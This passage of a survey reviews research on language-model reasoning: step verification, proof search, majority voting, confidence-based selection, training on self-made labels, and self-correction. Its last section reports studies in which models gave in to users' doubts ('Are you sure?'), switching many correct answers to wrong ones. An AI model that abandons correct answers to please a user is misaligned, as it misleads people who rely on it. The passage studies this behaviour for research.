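Suppose a logic solver checks each step before the model continues. From "Fae is a carnivore", the solver accepts both "Fae is not herbivorous" and "Fae is a mammal" because both follow, so its check gives no basis for preferring the first.

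In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate each reasoning step into a formal specification and a solver to test whether the conclusion follows. The step's score also depends on whether its assumptions come from the given facts or from acceptable common sense. If the score is too low, the model gets a short description of the fault and tries again from that step. On PrOntoQA, this method raised the share of correct final answers from 68% to 73% for Mistral-7B and from 92% to 97% for Qwen2.5-7B.

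Such a check can help after a wrong turn. A model that runs out of rules and makes one up, as in the Alex proof, can retry that step and may reach the conclusion it missed. But the score doesn't measure progress, so "Fae is a mammal" would still get a perfect score.

To choose between valid steps, a selector must estimate how much closer each one brings the proof to its goal. It can do this by sampling continuations from each step, as in Math-Shepherd, or by working backwards from the goal. In the Fae example, the only rule that leads to "not herbivorous" applies to carnivores, so once the model has shown that Fae is a carnivore, the next step is to apply that rule.

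For harder proofs, a search can start from both ends and run until the two halves meet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives the search effort for a proof of D steps, with b options at each step, as b^D for a brute-force search and 2b^(D/2) for a search from both ends. With two options per step and 20 steps, searching from both ends reduces the effort from about a million to about 2,000.

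The chance of guessing a whole proof correctly falls quickly as the number of forks grows. If a proof has five forks with two options each, a model that chooses at random and never backtracks has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. InstructGPT did much better than that on five-step proofs, but its chance of success would also shrink as proofs got longer.

### Newer models and longer searches

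The original PrOntoQA questions are now too easy for leading models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% correctly and GPT-5-nano 100%, without the solver's help. To find out whether newer models can plan, researchers need questions where choosing among the valid steps is harder.

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated networks in which 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches leave the starting point and only one leads to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps one must search along all the branches to know which first step is right. The forks in PrOntoQA's simple chains have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, because a property that is not the goal is an immediate dead end. Their problems had lookaheads from 2 to 800, with ten problems for each combination of lookahead and number of branches.

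In one version of the task, the model received a list of links between numbered points and had to find the whole path. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini handled longer searches than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but every model's accuracy dropped to zero at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, or at a smaller lookahead when there were more branches.

In the other version, each link became a sentence such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack," and the model had to give only the next step of a proof. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. At longer lookaheads, it stayed near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, as guessing would produce. OpenAI's larger o3 model, which the team could afford to test on only a few problems, also did no better than guessing at lookaheads of 300 and 512.

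The reasoning models rarely ran out of space to reason, and they tended to write less on the hardest problems. The researchers read R1's reasoning on 20 large problems where it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15, R1 overlooked a link it needed partway along, and in 5 it missed one of the branches at the start. It then usually reasoned correctly along the wrong branch.

This differs from the failure in 2022, when the model could have used the right fact but chose another. The models also failed on long chains with no forks, yet their accuracy was nearly perfect when the links were listed in order. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the next fact in a long, shuffled list, which better planning alone would not solve.

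More recent models still have trouble with long searches. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a chain of citations connects two scientific papers. It uses real papers published since April 2026, which the models could not have memorised, and adds false trails as long as the true path. When the path contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching before they reach the answer, even though they are given every fact they need.

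Results on planning problems are much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks in eight domains. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best of three classical planners, which are programs designed for such problems, solved 234.

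The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of these tasks, but GPT-5 solved 152. Like InstructGPT, GPT-5 evidently relied on familiar words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on them much less.

These results don't necessarily contradict the failures on long searches, because a model can sometimes plan without searching. In Blocksworld, a task about rearranging stacks of blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. The models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, but in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 tasks, compared with 22 for the best classical planner. A random network has no repetitive pattern to exploit, so a model has to search it.

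On short formal proofs, the 2022 pattern may have reversed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, used a proof checker that overlooks small slips in notation and finds the first real error. They report that leading models often have a good overall strategy but make mistakes carrying it out, including some logical errors that the same models reject when they see the step on its own. The hardest tasks, which require either a search through many combinations or very detailed proofs, remain far from solved.

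### Searching within one chain of thought

A reasoning model can try a branch and backtrack if it seems to have failed, all within one chain of thought. Choosing among finished candidates is often easier. In PrOntoQA, any proof that reaches an answer to the question using only valid steps is correct, even if it takes detours. A validity checker could therefore pick a correct proof from 40 samples whenever they included one, although it could not tell the model which valid step to take next. Saparov and He chose among their samples by probability, so their self-consistency test does not show how much such a checker would have helped.

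Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse when searching within one chain is better than drawing independent samples. In their theory, the advantage depends on how early in a failed attempt the model can locate its mistake. They count a step as a mistake if the model can no longer reach a correct solution from it, so even a logically valid step may be a mistake.

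Suppose again that there are five forks with two options each. If the model finds its first wrong turn after every failed attempt, it settles one fork each time and needs at most six attempts. If it finds only the last wrong turn, it may rule out just one ending at a time and need as many as 32. With 20 forks, the maximums are 21 and about a million attempts.

Wolf and colleagues prove that finding early mistakes can bring a similar improvement even if the model succeeds only some of the time. If it finds only late mistakes, the search has no lasting advantage over independent samples. The model must also avoid restarting from a branch it has already rejected, or it can loop.

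Experiments on backtracking have had mixed results. Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared searching within a single chain to best-of-N sampling. The single chain did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a game where players combine numbers to reach a target. One reason they give is that a model trained on fixed examples of search can get stuck with a poor strategy.

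Examples of failed branches can still be useful in training. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 50% of Blocksworld tasks after training that included wrong moves and backtracking, but only 29% after training on correct solutions alone. In Blocksworld, unlike in a logical proof, a legal but unhelpful move can undo earlier progress. Backtracking during the test helped with only a little over 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only the model trained with wrong moves solved, so the failed examples may mainly have taught it to choose better moves in the first place.

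Simply letting a model undo its moves helps less. In the step-by-step spatial tasks of *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), this option raised the accuracy of several weaker models by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. These models backtracked often and sometimes came across solutions they would otherwise have missed. Stronger models, including gpt-oss-120b, rarely backtracked, and their accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.8 points.

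## Majority votes and the model's own confidence

Saparov and He drew 40 samples per question for PrOntoQA proofs and chose among them by probability, but this improved the results only slightly. Repeated sampling helps much more on questions with a short final answer, because a program can count the answers and choose the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this majority vote and called it self-consistency.

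### Forty solutions to one question

Wang and colleagues gave each model a few worked examples and then a new question. The model wrote 40 solutions at a moderate temperature, and a program extracted the answer after "The answer is" in each one and returned the most common answer. The researchers compared this method with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token and so produces only one solution.

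One question described a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and asked for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One of its sampled solutions subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got 25, the right answer. The researchers hypothesized that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

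| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

The gains were smaller on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, perhaps partly because each question has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes cannot be split among several. On GSM8K, the best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model with a trained verifier. PaLM-540B beat that by a wide margin without a verifier, but it was about three times as large.

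Varied reasoning seems to matter more than varied prompts. When the researchers put the prompt's worked examples in 40 different orders and took one greedy solution for each order, a majority vote over LaMDA's solutions scored only 19.2% on GSM8K.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tested giving more weight to solutions that the model considered more probable. Weighting by a solution's total probability lowered PaLM's GSM8K score to 59.9%. That probability is a product over all the tokens, so a long solution gets almost no weight compared with a short one. Correcting for length gave 74.1%, about the same as an unweighted vote, because the corrected probabilities were nearly equal for all the solutions. The share of samples that agreed on the winning answer was more informative. Answers with a larger share were right more often, so a system could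 treat a narrow win as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

### When more votes make the answer worse

The correct answer doesn't need more than half the votes, only more than any other answer. Suppose it has 30% of the samples and seven wrong answers have 10% each. A vote of 100 samples is then right more than 99% of the time. Now suppose that one wrong answer has 40% and the other 30% of samples are scattered over many answers:

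| Samples | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that at least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 100 | 11% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | Nearly 100% |

Ten samples do slightly better than one because the scattered answers rarely win a vote. Beyond ten, each extra sample makes the 40% answer more likely to win.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. With enough samples, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, and further sampling cannot raise that share. They measured the ceiling using 256 published samples for each of 500 MATH problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88%. So on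 43% of the problems, the model had written the right answer but the vote returned a different one.

The same data support the idea that errors scatter. The correct answer had more than half the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it won with less than half on another 25%. Voting can't pick the correct answer unless it is the most common one, which also explains why voting stalled on MATH in the *Large Language Monkeys* experiment while coverage kept rising.

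Bay and Yearick conclude that a few dozen samples are enough for a vote. That is reasonable as an average, but a vote needs more samples when the leading answers are almost equally common. If the correct answer has 30% of the samples and a rival has 10%, about 25 samples will put the correct answer ahead of that rival 95% of the time. If the rival has 25%, the same reliability takes about 600 samples.

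### Are the samples too alike?

The paper describes a second limit, the correlation ceiling, which is easy to mistake for a limit on voting. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, mostly because some problems are easier than others. If ρ is the correlation between two such attempts, then n attempts per problem are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

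The value can never exceed 1/ρ. In the samples that Brown and colleagues published, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts per problem were worth about two. This limit applies to an experimenter estimating a model's average score on a benchmark, who would learn more by adding problems, but not to a vote on one question.

Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between samples for a single question. Across five separate sessions with the same model, its success rate on each problem varied barely more than chance would produce. The samples were in effect independent draws from the same distribution, but a majority vote still fails when the most common answer in that distribution is wrong.

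Correlated errors limit how much a vote among different models can help. Bay and Yearick cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Bay and Yearick suggest varying the prompts or mixing models to get more diverse answers, but they have not yet tested whether this raises that limit.

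A vote can also fail because the program that matches equivalent answers makes a mistake. If it treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, it splits the correct answer's votes, and a wrong answer may win. Kim and colleagues found that voting became much less accurate as this program made more mistakes.

### Certainty in the token probabilities

A plain vote ignores the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use them to score each response:

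self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σ log(V × p_ij), summed over every position i and every token j

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the size of the model's vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability the model gave to token j at position i. The score measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score for a position is 0 if each token has a probability of 25%, 0.43 if one has 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if one has 97% and the others 1% each.

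Self-certainty counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that the model didn't write. Perplexity, a more familiar measure, uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity favoured long responses and responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Self-certainty did not favour longer responses, and it gave low scores to responses without an answer.

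With 64 samples per MATH problem, choosing the response with the highest self-certainty scored 56.7%, compared with 49.1% for taking a single response and 63.4% for voting.

Kang and colleagues therefore combined voting with self-certainty. They ranked the N responses by self-certainty and gave the response at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. With p = 0, this is a plain vote, and with a very large p, the top-ranked response always wins. Suppose five responses, from most to least certain, give the answers 7, 12, 12, 20 and 20. A plain vote is a tie between 12 and 20, and certainty alone picks 7. With p = 1, the answer 7 gets 5 votes, 12 gets 4 + 3 = 7, and 20 gets 2 + 1 = 3, so 12 wins.

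This method scored 64.1% on MATH with 64 samples, 0.7 points more than a plain vote. The best p changed with the number of samples, and the researchers found it by trying several values on MATH itself. A user who had to fix p in advance might therefore gain less.

Self-certainty takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities, while a reward model may be as large as the model that writes the responses. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that well-trained reward models can beat voting, which self-certainty alone did not. Among reward models, Lightman and colleagues' process model clearly beat voting, but none of the verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained in their comparison of step labels did.

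### Dropping the least confident paths

An average over a whole response can hide a short stretch where the reasoning breaks down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look for these stretches. Their method, DeepConf, scores each position by its k most likely tokens:

confidence = −(1/k) × (sum of the logarithms of the k highest probabilities)

It may seem odd that low probabilities raise the score. But if the top token has nearly all the probability, the runners-up have very little, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. With k = 3, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 0.5% score 3.3, while 40%, 30% and 20% score 1.2. (*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which reuses the measure, gives the original k as 20.)

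DeepConf averages this score over windows of about 2,000 tokens. It then rates each reasoning path by its least confident window, the least confident tenth of its windows, or its last 2,000 or so tokens. In the simplest version, the model finishes every path before the system keeps the most confident 10% or 90% and takes a vote weighted by confidence.

Fu and colleagues used 512 paths per question. The last column shows the result of keeping the 10% of paths with the most confident endings:

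| Model and contest | One path | Plain vote | Vote of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The improvement from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem, and the fall from 92.9% to 88.9% is a little more than one. The researchers repeated each test 64 times, but always on the same problems, so the repeats don't show how the method would do on others. The gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT is larger, at about four problems. It came from dropping paths, since weighting all 512 by their average confidence scored 69.9%, almost the same as a plain vote.

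The losses occur when a model is confident and wrong. If its most confident paths share an error, dropping the rest removes the votes that could have outweighed it. Fu and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest keeping 90% of the paths as the safer setting, though the gains are small. They observe that confidence drops at words such as "wait" and "think again". DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced such words more often as its accuracy improved, so confidence may sometimes drop when a model detects a mistake.

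A second version saves computation by stopping weak paths early. The model first finishes 16 paths, which are used to set a confidence threshold. It abandons any later path with a window whose confidence falls below the threshold, and it stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this version cut the number of tokens by 84.7% and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for a plain vote. Kim and colleagues object that stopping methods like this assume the model writes its solutions one after another, whereas most systems write them in parallel. The user's wait may therefore shrink much less than the token count.

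### Text without a final answer

Counting identical answers doesn't work for essays or programs, because no two are likely to be the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could still work with a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other. In universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. This requires a model that can compare many long texts at once. In Kang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.3% with 8 candidates to 85.7% with 64.

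Self-certainty scores each response separately, so it can rank open-ended text. On programming problems, selecting by self-certainty gave better programs than greedy decoding with both an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model, and the advantage grew with more samples. Universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding with the smaller model. Programs are a favourable case, though, because tests can show which are right, whereas high certainty for an essay may only mean that the wording is conventional.

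### Training on the majority answer

Majority voting needs many samples for every question. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to get the benefit of voting from a single sample. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, uses questions without reference answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer serves as the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The method then trains the model on 32 of the responses using GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1.

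| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after | GPQA (science), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, though they trained without the answers. For AIME, they trained on the 30 questions 80 times. Their scores therefore show how well they adapted to a known set of questions and are not directly comparable to ordinary test scores. But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one benchmark, it also improved on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

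The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning shows how rewarding the majority answer changes a model's outputs. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by ten. If the correct answer has 40% of the samples and wins the vote, its share rises to 87%. If a wrong answer has 40% and the correct one has 30%, the wrong answer rises to 87% and the correct one falls to 6.5%. On a single question, training can therefore make one sample about as good as the original vote, or make an existing mistake much harder to undo.

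Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found that trained models could beat the original model's vote. The model votes again at every step, so training on one question can correct its vote on another. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC problems, both single samples and votes became more accurate during training.

Later work has focused on the weaknesses of this training. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that it depends heavily on the reliability of the voted labels, and lists several attempts to filter out doubtful labels by confidence. It also considers questions with several correct answers, where rewarding only the most common one discourages the rest. *SelectTTRL* (2026) argues that using the same amount of computation on every question is wasteful, because a model has little to learn from questions it already answers reliably.

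### Sharpening what the model already knows

A model can improve by training only on its own outputs, even though they give it no new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as "sharpening". A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be extremely hard. Training can make that response easier to generate.

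Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses among three equally likely endings, so each complete response has a probability of 20%. After B, it always writes the same ending, so that response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it misses the most probable response.

In the simplest form of sharpening, the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for a response. Training with a KL penalty of strength β ideally raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, this has the same effect on whole responses as a temperature of 0.5 has on single tokens.

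Huang and colleagues prove that a model can learn to produce the responses it rates highest by imitating the most probable of its own samples, provided that it already gives those responses enough probability. Reinforcement learning can sometimes remove this condition by deliberately exploring unlikely responses. The responses that a model rates highest may still be incorrect. To test whether they tend to be correct, the researchers drew 50 samples per question from seven models on six tasks and returned the most probable one. This often, but not always, beat greedy decoding.

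A solution's probability is still a weaker guide than a vote when many solutions share an answer. Suppose 20 different correct solutions have a probability of 2% each, and one wrong solution has 10%. The wrong solution is the most probable, but the correct answer gets about 40% of the samples. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that choosing the most probable sample improved accuracy much less than voting did.

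### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could improve substantially even when the rewards were random or wrong, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards: a coin flip, a reward for only incorrect answers, and a reward for agreeing with a majority answer known to be wrong.

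A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. Researchers disagree about what that is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the improvement to contamination, meaning the model had already seen benchmark questions in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also argues that the training activates memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model could also improve on a question it had never seen.

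*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead points to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. It argues that, with random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. According to the paper, its training questions were probably not in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. Even if so, the model could have seen the test questions before.

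These results make the largest TTRL gains hard to interpret, because those gains also came from the Qwen2.5-Math family. Zuo and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues' work as a reason to test other models, and the Llama results suggest that TTRL's gains are not confined to Qwen. Measuring how much the vote contributed would require training the same model on the same questions with random rewards.

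### How close self-made labels come to true ones

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) directly compared self-made labels with true ones in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A program generates the puzzles, which reduces the risk that a model has memorised them. The model wrote solutions and judged each one several times. The researchers kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed, paired accepted solutions with rejected ones, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. In the comparison runs, they used the true answers to decide which solutions were correct.

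Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of the puzzles before this training. One round of training on its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, and the best of the more elaborate schemes, which moved from easy puzzles to hard ones, reached 44.8%. Training with true answers reached 53.3%, so the best scheme using the model's own labels achieved about 60% of that gain. Further rounds did not reliably help. A third round moved accuracy from 43.3% to between 40.4% and 44.1%, depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the verdicts.

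The result depended strongly on the model. A 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter model that revised its solutions in response to its own verdicts reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. On general reasoning benchmarks, the gains were modest and scores sometimes fell.

A model can therefore learn without labels when its votes or verdicts are right often enough, and a strong model may need few labels or none. But neither agreement nor confidence can reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Scores can also rise when rewards are random, so a higher score alone does not prove that the model learned anything from its self-made labels.

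Self-training may be most useful as preparation for a smaller amount of labelled training. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 46.6% after one round of training with true answers, and 53.2% when a round of self-training came first. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, it solved 21.4% after the labelled round alone and 30.2% after both rounds. Part of the difference may come from the extra round of training.

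## Asking a model to check its own answer

A majority vote needs many answers to every question. A model can use less computation by writing one answer, then looking for mistakes in it and correcting them. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as test results or the true answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that it usually made answers less accurate.

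### Answer, review, revise

The method uses three prompts. The first is the question, the second is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the third is a request to improve the answer based on those problems. A second round repeats the last two prompts.

In one question, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first answered $18 because it removed the absent quarter from the guest list and then also multiplied by 0.75. When it reviewed its work, it found the mistake and corrected the answer to $24. On another question, about the cost of a month's yogurt, its first answer of $75 was right, but on review it reported a mistake and switched to a wrong answer.

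Huang and colleagues tested four models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. The table shows the models' accuracy before any review, after one review and after two.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
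| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, GPT-3.5's score fell from 26 to 25 and GPT-4's from 49 to 43 after each model reviewed its own answers twice.

GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA test sets, but the other models answered only 200 questions from each. So by the end of review, GPT-4-Turbo had only three fewer correct answers on GSM8K and two fewer on CommonSenseQA. These differences are too small to show that review harmed this model, though there is no sign that it helped.

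When asked to check its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept them 74.7% of the time. When it changed them, it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, for a net loss of 1.2 percentage points, or about 16 questions. On CommonSenseQA the net loss was 34 points, so at least 34% of all questions went from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. The wording of the request cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 2's accuracy collapsed even though its prompt said that the answer might be correct or incorrect. Two other wordings also did not improve accuracy for Llama 2 or GPT-4-Turbo.

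Review is hardest to get right when the model is already accurate. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, d the share of those that the review spoils, and g the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)g

Asking a model to review its answers raises its accuracy, a, only if g/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where g is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer and d is the chance that it changes a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones on GSM8K, so g had to be more than 21 times d for the review to raise accuracy.

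### Why earlier gains disappeared

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of prompt. Two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the true answer to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the loop ended before the model could change it. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, as it corrected four of its nine mistakes. Without the true answer, it got 13 fewer questions right after two reviews than before them.

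Checking GPT-3.5's answers against the correct ones raised its score on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing could explain most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that learns its choice is wrong can guess among the other four, and then among the remaining three if it is wrong again. Two rounds of random guesses would raise the score from 75.8% to about 88%.

Another method, multi-agent debate, has several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Its supporters had compared three debating copies with a vote among three answers, but each copy answers again in every round, so the debate used more responses than the vote. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, two rounds of debate used nine responses and scored 83.0%. A vote among three answers scored 82.5%, while a vote among nine, the fair baseline because it uses as many responses as the debate, scored 88.2%.

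A third kind of gain came from a vague first prompt. In one task from a method called Self-Refine, the model had to write sentences that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and the model then found the missing ones when it reviewed its answer. When Huang and colleagues replicated the task, the review raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, the first answer covered 81.8%, and the review lowered that to 75.1%.

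These results concern reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that reviewing its own response may help a model improve the style or safety, because models can judge fairly well whether a text is inappropriate.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

To correct itself, a model must notice an error and then fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they almost always agreed. For the fifth, a program marked most of the solutions.

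Models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9%, when it judged each step separately. GPT-3.5 scored 14.8% in that format. Asking about every step caught more mistakes than asking about the whole solution but also produced more false alarms, perhaps because each question is another chance for one.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, the researchers told it where the mistake was. The model rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and then continued from there. As a control, it did the same starting from a randomly chosen step.

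| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Telling the model where the mistake was clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title overstates how well the model could correct itself. The model repaired each solution only once and could make a new mistake later in the solution. Some right answers also changed, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

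Even this repair would lower the accuracy of a model that was already accurate enough. For the shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. By the formula above, the gains and losses cancel out at an accuracy of about 87%. That figure is rough because the share of right answers that the repair spoils is estimated from only 45 right answers, 3 of which were spoiled.

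In simulations, trying to correct mistakes became worthwhile on most tasks once the mistake locations were right about 60% to 70% of the time. Tyen and colleagues also trained a smaller model to find mistakes, each time training it on four tasks and testing it on the fifth. It did better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 38%.

### "Are you sure?"

A user who questions an answer also prompts the model to review it, but adds social pressure. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 gave in to such challenges almost every time. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in ten models on seven classification tasks, using five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

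The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57% and lowered accuracy by 23 points, while a challenge from a user who claimed a PhD in linguistics changed 47% and lowered it by 18. None of these challenges contained evidence about the question, so the larger losses must reflect deference to the user's doubt.

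The models were still more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. After the bare question, they changed 36% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones. The gap was wider for GPT-4, which changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones across all five challenges, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points. It had started with about 88% of its answers right, so it changed more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, accuracy would have fallen by nearly six points.

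Models therefore have some information about whether they are right. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had tested this more directly in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by asking models for the probability that their own answers were true. They found that large models could often estimate it.

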